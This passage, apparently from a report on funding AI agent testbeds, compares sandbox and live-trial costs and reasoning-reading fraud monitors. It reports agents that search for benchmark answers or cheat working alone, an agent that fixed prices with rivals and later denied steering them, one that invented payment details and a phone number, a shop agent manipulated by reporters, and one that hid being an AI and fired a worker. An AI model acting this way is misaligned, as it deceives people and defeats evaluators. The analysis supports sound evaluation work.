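| Copy of the bank's software | One complex product | $300,000 |
| Tasks | 200 at $1,000 each | $200,000 |
| Human baseline | Three clerks, one hour per task, $50 an hour | $30,000 |
| Model usage | 20 agents a year, eight attempts per task, $2 per attempt | $128,000 |
| Maintenance | Half an engineer's time, $100,000 a year | $200,000 |
| Security | Half a specialist's time, $100,000 a year | $200,000 |
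| Expected harm | A 1 per cent chance each year of $2 million in damage | $40,000 |
| Total | | $1,098,000 |

Model usage is less than 12 per cent of the total, so a proposal that budgeted only for model usage would leave out most of the cost. The total comes to about $17 for each of the 64,000 attempts. If only 24 of the 40 agent evaluations were informative, because the others had scoring faults or couldn't distinguish between agents, each informative evaluation would cost $45,750.

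Spending more can reduce the cost per informative result. If another $50,000 for better scoring and more careful comparisons raised the number of informative results from 24 to 32, each would cost about $35,900. Spending the same $50,000 on 25,000 further attempts with the faulty scoring would add no informative results.

### How long a testbed lasts

A testbed often stops being useful because AI systems master its tasks, sometimes quickly. When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best score was about 5 per cent, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). By September 2026, about 14 months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version and Epoch had declared the set saturated, meaning that models now score too close to the maximum for the results to be useful in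 comparing them.

ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve, may have an even shorter life. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) gave the best model's score at the launch in March 2026 as 0.5 per cent. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reported that on 3 September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard software and 99.9 per cent with software that used features designed by OpenAI. The puzzles could still separate models that used the standard software, but left almost no room for higher scores with the OpenAI features. How long a test stays useful therefore depends partly on how researchers connect the model to it.

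Leaked answers can end a test's usefulness even sooner. Models may learn the answers in training, as OpenAI found with SWE-bench Verified, or look them up during the test. Kapoor and colleagues found in logs that agents had searched Hugging Face for a benchmark's answers instead of doing the task. Keeping some tasks unpublished gives some protection, but someone has to pay for tasks that outsiders can't inspect and run the tests for everyone. Hugging Face cites an earlier review in which seven of 17 agent benchmarks had no unpublished tasks.

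A short useful life is most costly when a large share of the money goes into construction. The next table varies only the mock bank's useful life, keeping its initial costs at $530,000, its yearly costs at $284,000 and its output at 12 informative results a year.

| Useful life | Total cost | Cost per year of use | Cost per informative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | $672,000 | $1,344,000 | $112,000 |
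| 14 months, as for FrontierMath Tier 4 | $861,000 | $738,000 | $61,500 |
| 2 years | $1,098,000 | $549,000 | $45,750 |
| 4 years | $1,666,000 | $416,500 | $34,700 |

A simpler mock bank would cost $70,000 to build, with $20,000 for the website and $500 for each of 100 tasks. The $500,000 version would have to last about seven times as long to match its building cost per year. More useful results might still justify the higher price, but durability alone is unlikely to, because better models could make both versions too easy at about the same time.

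But the parts of a testbed don't all become outdated at the same time. Harder invoices could replace the old ones while the copied bank software, the logging and the boundary remained useful. Writing 200 new tasks every year for four years would bring total building costs to $1.1 million, compared with $2 million for four complete rebuilds. Barber and Denain found that companies that train agents do something similar, and may discard a task once a model passes it about 70 per cent of the time. A bank could also keep some easy invoices to check that a new version of its agent hasn't become worse.

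Repairs can also extend a test's life, but they cost money. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes an update that addressed errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. A builder with no money left after launch could not have paid for that work.

### Who pays when the plan goes wrong

How a funder pays for a testbed determines who loses money if it costs more than expected, and affects whether anyone is responsible for the testbed a year later.

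| Way of paying | Who bears an overrun | Who maintains the testbed |
|---|---|---|
| Small grant | Usually the researchers, who must cut the work or find more money | The researchers while the grant lasts, then perhaps nobody |
| Single fixed-price contract | The supplier, unless the buyer changes the specification | The supplier, if the contract pays for it |
| Prize | The entrants, including those who win nothing | Nobody, unless the rules require it |
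| Usage credits | The researchers, once the credits run out | Someone with another source of money, since credits don't pay staff |

Grant terms can put financial risk on researchers. According to the AI Security Institute's *Grants*, its Challenge Fund offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project. The institute pays monthly in arrears, after researchers report on their milestones, and considers paying in advance only in exceptional cases. A small charity would have to pay its engineers before it received the money. This protects the funder if work stops, but it may exclude teams without savings.

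A fixed-price contract is easiest to write when the buyer can specify the product, as with a copy of existing bank software. It suits the invention of new frauds less well, because the supplier can't know how long that will take and will either charge for the risk or do only the minimum required. The buyer could instead reimburse the actual cost, but would then pay for any overrun. Either contract should cover repairs after delivery and give other researchers the right to use the code.

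Prizes suit work whose quality a judge can check cheaply. Bounties work in a similar way, and Barber and Denain mention that the company Prime Intellect offers them for training environments. To judge a testbed, someone would need to test it with planted flaws and look for scoring mistakes, which would cost money on top of the prize. A funder could hold back part of the prize until the winner had maintained the testbed for a year.

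Usage credits could cover the mock bank's $128,000 model bill, but not the $400,000 for maintenance and security. Credits from one supplier may also limit which models the researchers can compare. They are most useful alongside a grant or contract that pays the staff.

### Current programmes

The largest recent funding call aimed directly at sandboxes for groups of agents offered up to $10 million. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced it on 11 June. Google DeepMind is funding it with Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation, Google.org and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. Applications closed on 8 August. The funders expected to announce awards in autumn 2026 and had published no list of them by early October.

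The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* offers awards of either up to $300,000 or $300,000 to $1 million, for one or two years. The $10 million would pay for 33 smaller projects or 10 larger ones at the maximum award. Testbeds are one of four research areas in the call, so they may receive only part of the money. Schmidt Sciences' page of the same title excludes toy systems, commercial products and work on the safety of single agents. A mock bank for testing one invoice agent would therefore be ineligible, while a market of agents from many firms could qualify.

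The mock bank's budget shows how tight the $1 million upper limit would be for such a market. The two-year cost is $1,058,000, excluding the expected harm, which nobody pays for in advance. Credits for all the model usage would reduce this to $930,000, leaving $70,000 for overheads. Schmidt Sciences limits overheads to 10 per cent on projects it funds, so a university that wants more would have to cover the difference itself.

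Schmidt Sciences also pays for multi-year projects one year at a time and doesn't guarantee the next payment. This lets it stop a project that is going badly, but the builders can't promise outside users that the testbed will exist in its second year. It doesn't guarantee extensions either, so a team that falls behind may run out of time before the first experiment.

The Alignment Project is a broader fund led by the AI Security Institute (AISI). Its first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project*. The fund can also provide computing credits and advice from AISI's researchers. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reports that OpenAI contributed $7.5 million and said its money would not influence the selection. The fund supports fields as varied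 as cryptography and cognitive science, so a testbed builder would have to compete with theorists. Applications are closed, and AISI thinks it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026.

At those grant sizes, £10 million, which is also the budget of ARIA's Scaling Trust Arena, would pay for between 10 and 200 projects, or about 22 at the first round's average of roughly £450,000. If it funded 200 projects, each would get £50,000, or about $63,000 at the exchange rate in Business Today's report. That is less than the $70,000 needed to build even the simple mock bank, but it could pay for new tasks or an audit of an existing testbed.

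The AI Safety Fund is older and has less left to spend. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* describes a pool of more than $10 million, created in October 2023 with money from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic funders. The forum, an industry body founded by those four companies, took over the fund after its first administrator announced its own closure in June 2025. The fund has distributed two rounds of grants and announced new recipients in December 2025. The remaining money will go to narrowly defined projects on urgent problems, so it might suit a missing component of a testbed better than a whole one.

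LawZero has far more money for a different purpose. This Canadian non-profit, founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is developing Scientist AI, a system meant to monitor and restrain other AI agents. BetaKit reports that the Canadian and German governments have given it C$300 million, which will pay for more researchers, a Berlin office and dedicated computing in Canada. Unlike a one-year grant, this funding lets LawZero keep its engineers when a project runs late. It also puts far more money into one technical approach than any of the grant programmes does.

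## The arguments for many cheap environments and for fewer deployable systems

Funders with less money than LawZero's backers face a similar choice between paying for several practice environments like the simple mock bank and paying for one invoice agent or fraud monitor good enough to use with real customers. Neither option has a standard published defence, so a funder has to piece the arguments together from what researchers, companies and other funders say. Even Kapoor and colleagues, who argue for testing agents in real settings, want these tests to complement benchmarks rather than replace them.

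### The case for many cheap environments

The argument has five premises:

1. Nobody knows in advance which failures of AI agents will matter most.
2. Varied environments reveal more kinds of failure than a single environment does.
3. Failures inside a sandbox harm nobody.
4. Small teams can afford to build cheap environments, so more people can contribute ideas.
5. A funder loses little by discarding an environment that proves useless.

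A bank knows from years of losses that altered account numbers and duplicate payments matter, and it should test for those first. But its experience comes from clerks, and an agent may fail in ways that clerks don't. Backlund and Petersson built Vending-Bench to measure whether models stay coherent over long periods. One model tried to contact the FBI about a $2 fee, which they presumably hadn't expected. A funder that supports research on many kinds of agents has even less experience to rely on than the bank.

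The best evidence for variety comes from a change to Vending-Bench. The original has one agent and one machine, while a later version, the Arena, puts several agents' machines in the same place. Futurism reports that Claude formed a cartel there, which raised the price of bottled water to $3. Claude also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and denied this several simulated months later. *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026) reports that in another competition GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. More runs of the original could not have revealed this behaviour, because its agent had no rivals.

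More environments don't always mean more variety, though. *AutoVend* lists five simulated businesses besides the vending machines: Merchant-Bench and StoreBench (one online store each), Business Arena (a cross-border shop), E-Commerce Bench (up to four online stores) and RetailBench (a supermarket). All five score the agent mainly on the business's financial performance. Some duplication is useful, since a weakness that appears in two independently built shops is less likely to come from a bug in one of them. But a funder looking for new failures would probably learn more from a change like adding rivals than from another shop with different stock. The funder could ask applicants to name a failure that existing environments can't produce.

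If ten environments each had an independent 20 per cent chance of revealing a particular failure, there would be an 89 per cent chance that at least one would reveal it. If all ten lacked the feature that triggers the failure, none would reveal it.

The hacking evaluations that reached real companies in 2026 are an obvious objection to the claim that sandbox failures are harmless. That claim holds only if someone pays for containment and checks it. Backlund and Petersson also worry that developers who train their models to do well on Vending-Bench may strengthen the models' ability to manage money and resources, which is useful to a business but also to a dangerous AI system. Containment can't address this risk, but they consider it worth taking because people need warning before such abilities emerge. Funding many public environments increases the risk, since developers can train on them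 too.

Small teams can build something useful. Vending-Bench has two authors, who built their agent with AISI's free Inspect software. Most runs took five to ten hours. The Cooperative AI Foundation and its partners reserve their smaller awards for exploratory projects, pilot studies and focused technical work. Independent researchers can apply, but they need a non-profit organisation to manage the money.

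People usually worry that small teams will leave their environments unmaintained. This hardly matters for a one-off experiment, provided the team saves its code, logs and model versions, but it matters a great deal if other groups use the environment to compare agents. Kapoor and colleagues point out that anyone who repairs a benchmark must rerun the earlier models to keep old and new scores comparable. An environment therefore can't be both easy to discard and a lasting standard, and its funder should decide at the start which it is paying for. Disposable environments should have an end date, so that people don't keep citing scores from a test that nobody repairs.

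### The simulated shop and the real ones

A variety of cheap environments helps little if they all lack the same feature of real life. Andon Labs provides some evidence on this, because it has had agents run similar businesses in simulation and in real premises.

In the original simulation, Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned its $500 into an average of $2,218, the best result of any model. A person who tried the task once, for five hours, finished with $844. But only three of Claude's five runs made a gain, and in the worst it sold nothing. The agents typically failed by misreading delivery schedules, forgetting orders or getting stuck in long, irrelevant exchanges. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between these breakdowns and when the model's short-term memory filled up. In its best run, Claude noticed that sales rose at weekends, a pattern the programmers had built into the simulation.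 It couldn't have discovered anything about customers that they had left out.

Anthropic describes the real shop as a logical next step, to see how the simulated results would translate to the physical world. In the first phase, the agent found unusual products quickly and refused requests for harmful goods. It also made mistakes that few human shopkeepers would. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online, the agent only said it would consider the offer. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account it had invented. On 1 April 2025 it announced that it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered the confusion, though the agent had found that some of what it had been told about its surroundings was false.

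For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and gave the agent better tools, including a record of what each item had cost. Anthropic also opened shops in New York and London. Weeks with a loss became rare. Anthropic thinks one of the most effective changes was making the agent check prices and delivery times before it made an offer.

A second agent, acting as chief executive, was less successful. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent after it arrived, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The two agents sometimes chatted all night about "eternal transcendence". They were also close to agreeing to buy onions at a fixed future price, a type of contract that has been illegal in the United States since 1958, when an employee warned them.

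The table compares the failures that Andon Labs, Anthropic and the press have reported in the simulations and in these office shops.

| Failure | Simulations | Office shops |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed that goods had arrived, then gave up trading | Yes | Not reported |
| Fixed prices with rivals | Yes, once there were rivals | Not reported |
| Gave discounts to persuasive customers | Impossible in the original, where customers couldn't talk | Yes |
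| Asked for payment to an invented account | Not reported | Yes |
| Believed a false claim about a staff vote | Not reported | Yes |
| Offered an illegal wage | Not reported | Yes |
| Drifted into long, irrelevant messages | Yes | Yes |

The models, tools and tasks all differed, so this isn't a controlled comparison, and some failures may have gone unreported. Still, the last row suggests that a cheap simulation can reveal a weakness that also appears in real use. Several of the failures seen only in the offices began with someone talking to the agent, and a simulation could include such people once its designers knew they mattered.

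Andon Labs has made changes of this kind. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports that the newer simulation adds hostile suppliers and delays, based on lessons from real deployments. The onion contract is harder to anticipate because few designers would think to include a law about onions.

The real shops don't clearly show which change improved the agent. Anthropic changed the models, instructions and tools during the same period, and its employees grew tired of asking for discounts. When Anthropic then invited *Wall Street Journal* reporters to test the agent, they manipulated it into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The better results in the office may therefore have come partly from easier customers. A simulation could have kept the customers the same while the researchers changed one thing at a time.

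### The case for fewer deployable systems

This argument has three premises:

1. Real use produces failures that no designer scripted.
2. People who adopt AI systems need safety tools that work.
3. Connecting a system to real software, staff and rules is itself a research problem.

Unscripted failures are a reason to fund live trials, and the need for working tools is a reason to fund something like the bank's fraud monitor. The shops provide good evidence of unscripted failures but little evidence that a funder could build a safety tool that people would adopt.

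Live trials can also harm people. Andon Market, Andon Labs' street shop in San Francisco, has staff and job applicants as well as customers. bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report, says that Luna, the agent in charge, didn't always tell applicants that it was an AI. When one applicant remarked that its camera was off, Luna replied that it had no face. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Luna, which had forgotten the lateness policy it had written, dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts.

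Human supervision limits such harm, but it also means researchers can learn less from the trial. For example, Andon Labs guarantees the workers' pay, so the trial can't show what would happen if an agent really controlled the payroll. Supervisors can still record each mistake before correcting it.

### What open-world evaluations involve

The long, messy tests that Kapoor and colleagues call *open-world evaluations* are meant to show what an agent can do at its best, because an ability that needs favourable conditions today may soon be common. Researchers should define the ability they are measuring, rehearse the test, monitor the agent live, record every human intervention, and publish the logs and costs. Almost every earlier evaluation in their survey left out at least one important step.

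For their own first test, Kapoor and colleagues had an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 create a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, publish a privacy policy, complete Apple's forms and submit the app for review. Apple approved it ten days later. People intervened five times, but only once because of a mistake by the agent, which had lost track of its login details. The other four were due to Apple's rules, the researchers' approval step and a software crash.

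Although the agent succeeded, the logs showed that it had invented a phone number for Apple's form instead of asking the researchers for one. Apple also approved the app despite badly formatted screenshots and a sound switch that did nothing. A real reviewer's decision is therefore not always a better measure than a carefully written scoring program.

The test cost about $1,000, of which only $25 went on writing and submitting the app. The rest went on checking for Apple's answer, because the researchers had set the agent to check every five minutes instead of the usual 30. Setup cost another $50 and took about eight hours of staff time. The table lists the costs of nine other projects in the survey, which covers February 2025 to March 2026.

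| Project | Length | Reported cost | What the agents achieved | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing a Pokémon game | Weeks | Not disclosed | Progress through the story | Stuck in one place for about 80 hours |
| AI Village, where agents pursue open-ended goals | Months | About $50,000 a year | Word games and a newsletter | Invented facts and unproductive loops |
| Writing a web browser | 1 week | $10,000–$50,000 | Displayed real websites | Far from ready for release |
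| Writing a C compiler | 2 weeks | About $20,000 | Compiled the Linux kernel | Bug fixes eventually broke other features |
| Office tasks at Epoch AI | Hours | $20–$200 a month | Partial success | Invented data and trouble with basic screen controls |
| Writing a design tool | About 25 hours | About $200 | Followed a long plan | No independent check |
| Rewriting Next.js, a tool for building websites | About 1 week | About $1,100 | Covered 94 per cent of its functions | Relied heavily on existing software and tests |
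| Training a model to act as a computer | Hours to days | $20–$200 a month | Succeeded with human guidance | Cheated when working alone |
| Speeding up the training of a small model | Days | Under $100 | Improvements of 11–19 per cent | No way to work out why a change helped |

Most of these figures are for computing or subscriptions, so a funder would have to add staff costs. An expert may need a long time to judge the result. Kapoor and colleagues warn that some logs run to hundreds of millions of tokens (fragments of text), too long for anyone to read in full. They found no clear relationship between a project's cost and its difficulty.

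Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers can't repeat these tests exactly. Websites change, and later agents may find descriptions of the task online. With only a few runs, chance may affect the results more than the difference between two models does, so the results aren't a reliable way to rank agents. Human help can make an agent seem more independent than it was. Others can check the interpretation against published logs, but the logs don't show what would happen on a second attempt.

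Failures in such a test are more informative about safety than successes. The invented phone number shows that the agent can make up data when it fills in a form. A correct number would have been only weak evidence that the agent always gives correct ones. A single live trial can therefore justify delaying a release, but rarely going ahead with it.

### Integration, products and the budget

The app test also supports the claim that connecting a system to the real world is a research problem. The code was easy, but logins, security prompts and Apple's review caused delays. The lessons may be narrow, because a team that learns how Apple limits automated clicking still knows little about a bank's payment checks. The case for public funding is stronger when the team tries several real systems, or turns the obstacles into an environment that others can use.

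Some adopters need better safety tools. Kapoor and colleagues used OpenClaw, software that lets an agent operate a computer, despite its known security risks, which they expect to slow its adoption. But if companies need a tool badly, they might pay for it themselves, and a safety grant would then subsidise a product. Economic theory suggests an exception when much of the harm falls on other people. For example, a bank has less reason to buy a monitor that mainly protects other banks' customers than one that prevents its own losses.

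In their funding call, the Cooperative AI Foundation and its partners ask whether a market, coordination or incentive failure makes commercial interests unlikely to solve the problem. Companies can join a project but can't lead it. Schmidt Sciences, which manages the call, normally lets recipients keep the intellectual property, so a funder that wants a tool to be free for everyone should write that into the grant.

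Research and publicity can be hard to separate. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for Andon Market except to market the company behind it. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the founders want to learn what an agent can handle and use this to improve benchmarks. Both could be true, and a funder can judge such a project better by what its developers promise to publish than by their stated motives.

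A single real system can also use up the whole budget. Andon Market's rent of $7,500 a month comes to $270,000 over three years, and Luna received another $100,000 to spend. That total of $370,000 would pay for five of the $70,000 mock banks. The shop was losing money and had no customers when a reporter visited, according to the September Slashdot headline. Researchers can still use a shop without customers to test how an agent manages staff, but they learn little about how the agent treats shoppers.

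Real settings needn't be expensive, however. Kapoor and colleagues argue that as agents improve, building a realistic sandbox takes so much engineering that testing in the real environment may be more efficient as well as more valid. Their app test is an example, though it was cheap partly because Apple provided the store and the reviewers. Researchers studying how an agent handles a bank failure can't use a real one as a test. The argument is strongest where the real environment already exists, its owner allows the test and mistakes are easy to reverse.

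### The facts that would settle the choice

The choice between cheap environments and deployable systems depends largely on how many serious failures appear only in real use. A funder could collect 50 failures from live trials and ask builders who hadn't seen those failures to make cheap simulations of the same businesses. If 45 of the failures also appeared in the simulations, live trials would add little for the money, but if only ten did, the funder would have a good reason to pay for more trials. Andon Labs' shops suggest that some failures appear in simulations and others only in real use, but they don't show the proportion of each.

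Adding cheap environments is more useful when they reveal different failures. Researchers could run the same agents through several of the simulated shops that *AutoVend* lists and count the failures that appear in only one shop. If mostly the same failures appear in every shop, the next grant should go to a different kind of environment or to a live trial.

For live trials, the funder needs to know whether supervision keeps harm low enough while leaving the agent enough freedom to fail in informative ways. An agent running a vending machine seems to meet both conditions, but a hacking agent on the open internet probably doesn't, because a supervisor may notice the damage too late.

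When a proposal is for a safety tool, the funder should find out who would install it and whether they would pay for it without the grant. For a monitor designed for banks, the funder could ask a bank to commit staff and part of the cost of a trial before awarding the grant. The bank may not want the monitor if it won't contribute anything, and it probably doesn't need the grant if it offers to pay the full cost.

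## How to divide a budget between cheap tests and costly systems

A funder has to decide what to fund this year even if it doesn't yet know how many failures appear only in real use. It should first decide whether it wants to measure something, such as how often invoice agents pay fraudsters, or to find something, such as a monitor that stops the fraud. To measure the rate, it would average the results of several tests, so an error in any of them affects the answer, whereas finding a monitor takes only one successful project. The prices and probabilities in the examples below are illustrative unless a source is named.

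### Measuring a failure rate

Suppose the funder has £1 million. It could pay for twenty sandboxes at £50,000 each and average their results, or it could pay for one live trial. Each sandbox gives a wrong estimate partly for reasons it shares with the others, such as simulated suppliers who never argue, and partly for reasons of its own, such as an odd choice of invoices. Averaging the results of k sandboxes reduces only the separate errors:

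error variance of the average = T + S/k

T is the variance of the shared error and S is the variance of each sandbox's separate error. Variance here means the average squared error, so a variance of 25 corresponds to a typical error of 5 percentage points.

If S is 100 and T is 9, the average of twenty sandboxes has an error variance of 9 + 100/20 = 14. That is more accurate than a live trial with a variance of 25, and so is the average of just seven sandboxes, which cost £350,000. But if T is 36, twenty sandboxes have a variance of 41, and adding more cannot bring it below 36, so the live trial is more accurate.

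The sandboxes' own results can't reveal T. If all twenty report failure rates between 4 and 6 per cent, that suggests their separate errors are small, but they could all be wrong by the same amount. For example, the customers in Vending-Bench's original shop couldn't talk, so twenty versions of it would all have recorded zero cases of a customer persuading the agent to give a discount.

A funder can reduce the shared error by making the sandboxes less alike. Suppose 24 of the 36 came from one bank simulator that every team had copied. If the teams instead used four independently written simulators, with five sandboxes on each, that part would fall to 6 and the total error to 12 + 6 + 5 = 23, slightly better than the live trial.

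Dividing the money is reasonable when nobody knows T. The table is based on the assumption that halving a live trial's budget doubles its variance.

| How the funder spends £1 million | Error variance if T = 9 | Error variance if T = 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty sandboxes | 14 | 41 |
| One live trial | 25 | 25 |
| Ten sandboxes and a half-size live trial, weighted equally | 17.25 | 24 |

The divided budget is never far from the best result, whereas spending everything on sandboxes could turn out badly. But a live trial may have large fixed costs, such as legal work and insurance, so half the money might buy much less than half the evidence. A live trial can also have errors that more money won't reduce. For example, the customers in Anthropic's office shop were unusual, many of them tried to fool the agent, and recording more of their purchases would not have made them more typical.

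### Correcting cheap measurements with a few costly ones

*Multi-fidelity methods* use a few expensive, realistic measurements to correct many cheap, less realistic ones. Engineers use them to correct quick simulations of a wing, for instance, with a few detailed ones. The simplest version needs some cases that researchers have tested both ways:

corrected failure rate = sandbox rate on all cases + (live rate − sandbox rate) on the paired cases

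Suppose researchers copy 2,000 real invoices into the mock bank, with the customers' permission, and the agent gets 5 per cent wrong. They choose 200 of these invoices at random and let the agent handle the originals under supervision. On those 200, it makes 8 mistakes in the mock bank (4 per cent) and 14 in real use (7 per cent). The difference is 3 percentage points, so the corrected failure rate is 5 + 3 = 8 per cent. The correction removes the shared error on average, but it is uncertain because it comes from only 200 pairs.

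The mock bank is worth including only if the agent makes mistakes on the same invoices there as in real use. At £200 to supervise each real invoice and £2 for each mock one, combining the two tests costs £44,000. If 7 of the 8 mock mistakes also occurred in real use, the best-weighted combination would be as precise as a live test of about 320 invoices, which would cost £64,000, so the mock bank would save money. If only 3 did, the combination would be as precise as a live test of about 211 invoices, which would cost only £42,200, and the mock bank would add almost nothing.

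The method is weak at detecting rare failures. If the agent makes a disastrous payment on one in every 1,000 real invoices but never in the mock bank, there is an 82 per cent chance that the 200 supervised invoices will include no such payment. Researchers also need new pairs when a different model runs the agent, because that model may make different mistakes.

### Finding a method that works

The calculation changes when the funder wants a working monitor. Twenty independent projects, each with a 10 per cent chance of success, together have an 88 per cent chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of at least one success. If a single large project with the same total budget has a 50 per cent chance, the small projects are the better choice.

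But the projects may all depend on one premise. Suppose every team builds a monitor that reads the agent's written reasoning, which can work only if the reasoning reveals the fraud. If there is a 40 per cent chance that it does, and each project then has a 25 per cent chance of success, each project still has a 10 per cent chance overall. But the chance that at least one of the 20 succeeds is only 0.4 × (1 − 0.75²⁰) ≈ 40 per cent, so the large project is the better choice. Ten small projects would already have a 38 per cent chance, so the other ten add almost nothing.

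The next table spreads the same twenty projects over more premises, each with an independent 40 per cent chance of holding.

| Number of premises | Projects for each premise | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 40% |
| 2 | 10 | 61% |
| 4 | 5 | 77% |
| 20 | 1 | 88% |

Testing even a second premise is enough to do better than the large project. A funder can lose this advantage by specifying the method in its call for proposals. The American Commission on Government Procurement (1972) criticised military programmes in which companies competed to build prototypes only after the agency had chosen the technical approach. The prototypes then differed little in cost or design.

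The funder must also be able to tell which projects have succeeded. On average, two of twenty independent projects would produce a working monitor. A test that passes 80 per cent of working monitors and 10 per cent of the others would, on average, pass 1.6 of the two that work and 1.8 of the eighteen that don't. Fewer than half of the monitors that pass would work, so the funder needs to keep some money for testing them more rigorously.

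### How many projects at once

*The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959), written for the United States Air Force at RAND, a research organisation, presents a model for deciding how many projects to run at the same time. The model favours parallel projects when the hoped-for advance is large, nobody knows which approach is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the finished system. A £50,000 experiment that guides the choice of a £1 million monitor would fit this description, but a £600,000 experiment probably wouldn't.

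*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) recounts an example from a 1961 article by Nelson, who illustrated the idea with the development of a fighter aircraft. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. Test flights then show whether the design is good, and each design has a 40 per cent chance of being so. A good design needs another $50 million and 20 months, while a poor one needs another $100 million and 50 months. The table gives the average results, including Nelson's assumption that each month of development costs the air force $1 million in delay.

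| Plan | Development cost | Time | Total with the cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90.0m | 58.0 months | $148.0m |
| Two at once | $88.0m | 50.8 months | $138.8m |
| Three at once | $90.8m | 46.5 months | $137.3m |
| Four at once | $96.5m | 43.9 months | $140.4m |
| Up to three, one after another | $80.4m | 65.7 months | $146.1m |

The second prototype saves more than it costs, because it raises the chance of having a good design from 40 to 64 per cent. A third makes development more expensive but faster, and building three at once is the best plan if saving a month is worth $1 million.

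In the last row, Scherer added a plan that Nelson didn't consider, which is to build one prototype, test it and start another only if the first is poor. It is the cheapest of the five plans but also the slowest, and it is the best choice if a month of delay costs less than about $510,000. An AI funder therefore has to estimate the cost of waiting, which may be low if the research concerns agents that no bank will use for years, but high if banks are about to release them.

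Running projects in two rounds captures much of the benefit of both approaches. In one of Scherer's calculations, each project has a 1 per cent chance of success. With a single round, the most profitable plan is to run 108 projects, which gives a 66 per cent chance of at least one success. With two rounds, the most profitable plan is to run up to 174 projects, which raises the chance to 83 per cent, and the funder can cancel the second round if the first succeeds. Adding a second round raises profits substantially, but a third or fourth adds little. Scherer's earlier work also found that the first round should be smaller than the later ones, since an early success makes the rest unnecessary.

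Funders may find it hard to pick the best project in advance. Scherer describes how the United States initially supported five ways of producing material for an atomic bomb, and how the order in which they seemed promising changed several times between 1940 and 1943. He also warns that parallel projects lose value when one organisation runs them all and favours the same broad approach.

Parallel projects also need coordination. RAND's *Exploring Parallel Development in the Context of Agile Acquisition* advises planners to assess technical risks accurately and to decide who is responsible for integration and testing. If five teams test their fraud monitors on five different sets of invoices, the funder won't know which monitor is best.

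### Which project to fund first

The order of projects matters when the funder can stop after a success. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) gives an example in which a company can develop one or both of two technologies but will use only one. Alpha costs 15 and has an even chance of saving 100 or 55. Omega costs 20, takes twice as long, and has a 20 per cent chance of saving 240 but otherwise saves nothing. At the example's interest rate, alpha alone is worth 55.5 and omega alone only 19.7.

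Even so, the company should develop omega first. If omega succeeds, the company can stop and save the cost of alpha. If it starts with alpha and gets 55, it will still want to try omega. Starting with omega is worth 56.3 on average and starting with alpha 55.9. The most valuable project therefore isn't always the one to try first, though the gain here is small.

Weitzman's general rule gives every project a *reservation price*, the sure reward that would make the searcher indifferent between accepting it and paying to try the project. The searcher tries the project with the highest reservation price first and stops when the best result so far exceeds the reservation price of every remaining project. If a project either succeeds or yields nothing, and delay costs nothing, then

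reservation price = R − c/p,

where R is the value of success, c is the cost and p is the chance of success.

Suppose a working fraud monitor is worth £3 million, whichever project produces it. A £50,000 project with a 10 per cent chance of producing one has a reservation price of £2.5 million. A £1 million project with a 50 per cent chance has a reservation price of £1 million. The funder should try the small projects first because their reservation price is higher. If the funder ran up to twenty independent small projects one at a time and stopped at the first success, it would spend about £440,000 on average.

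The rule assumes that the projects' results are independent. If the small projects all share the premise that has a 40 per cent chance of holding, five failures in a row reduce that chance to 14 per cent. The sixth project then has only a 3.4 per cent chance of success, compared with 10 per cent if the projects were independent, and its reservation price falls to about £1.5 million. The funder should probably turn to a project with a different premise.

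Weitzman acknowledges that the best order can become very complicated when results are related. He thinks it plausible that a searcher should favour a project whose result reveals something about the others. For the monitors, such a project might be a direct test of whether the agent's reasoning mentions fraud. Adam (1999), in *Learning while Searching for the Best Alternative*, showed that reservation prices still give the best order for many kinds of learning during a search.

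Weitzman's rule also doesn't cover running projects at the same time or abandoning one halfway. It doesn't suit a funder that can afford only one project; such a funder should choose alpha. And it doesn't allow a searcher to accept an option without testing it, as a bank might when it installs a monitor because the supplier has a good reputation. *Whether or not to open Pandora's box* (Doval, 2017) found that allowing this can change both the order of the tests and the point at which to stop.

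### What happened to network testbeds

Computer network researchers faced a similar choice, which Anderson, Blumenthal and colleagues (2006) called the testbed dilemma in *Conceptual Design Project Execution Plan*. Testbeds with many real users gave realistic results, but their operators couldn't risk radical experiments because people depended on the service. Other testbeds allowed radical experiments but used artificial traffic or a few volunteers, so their results were less informative about real use.

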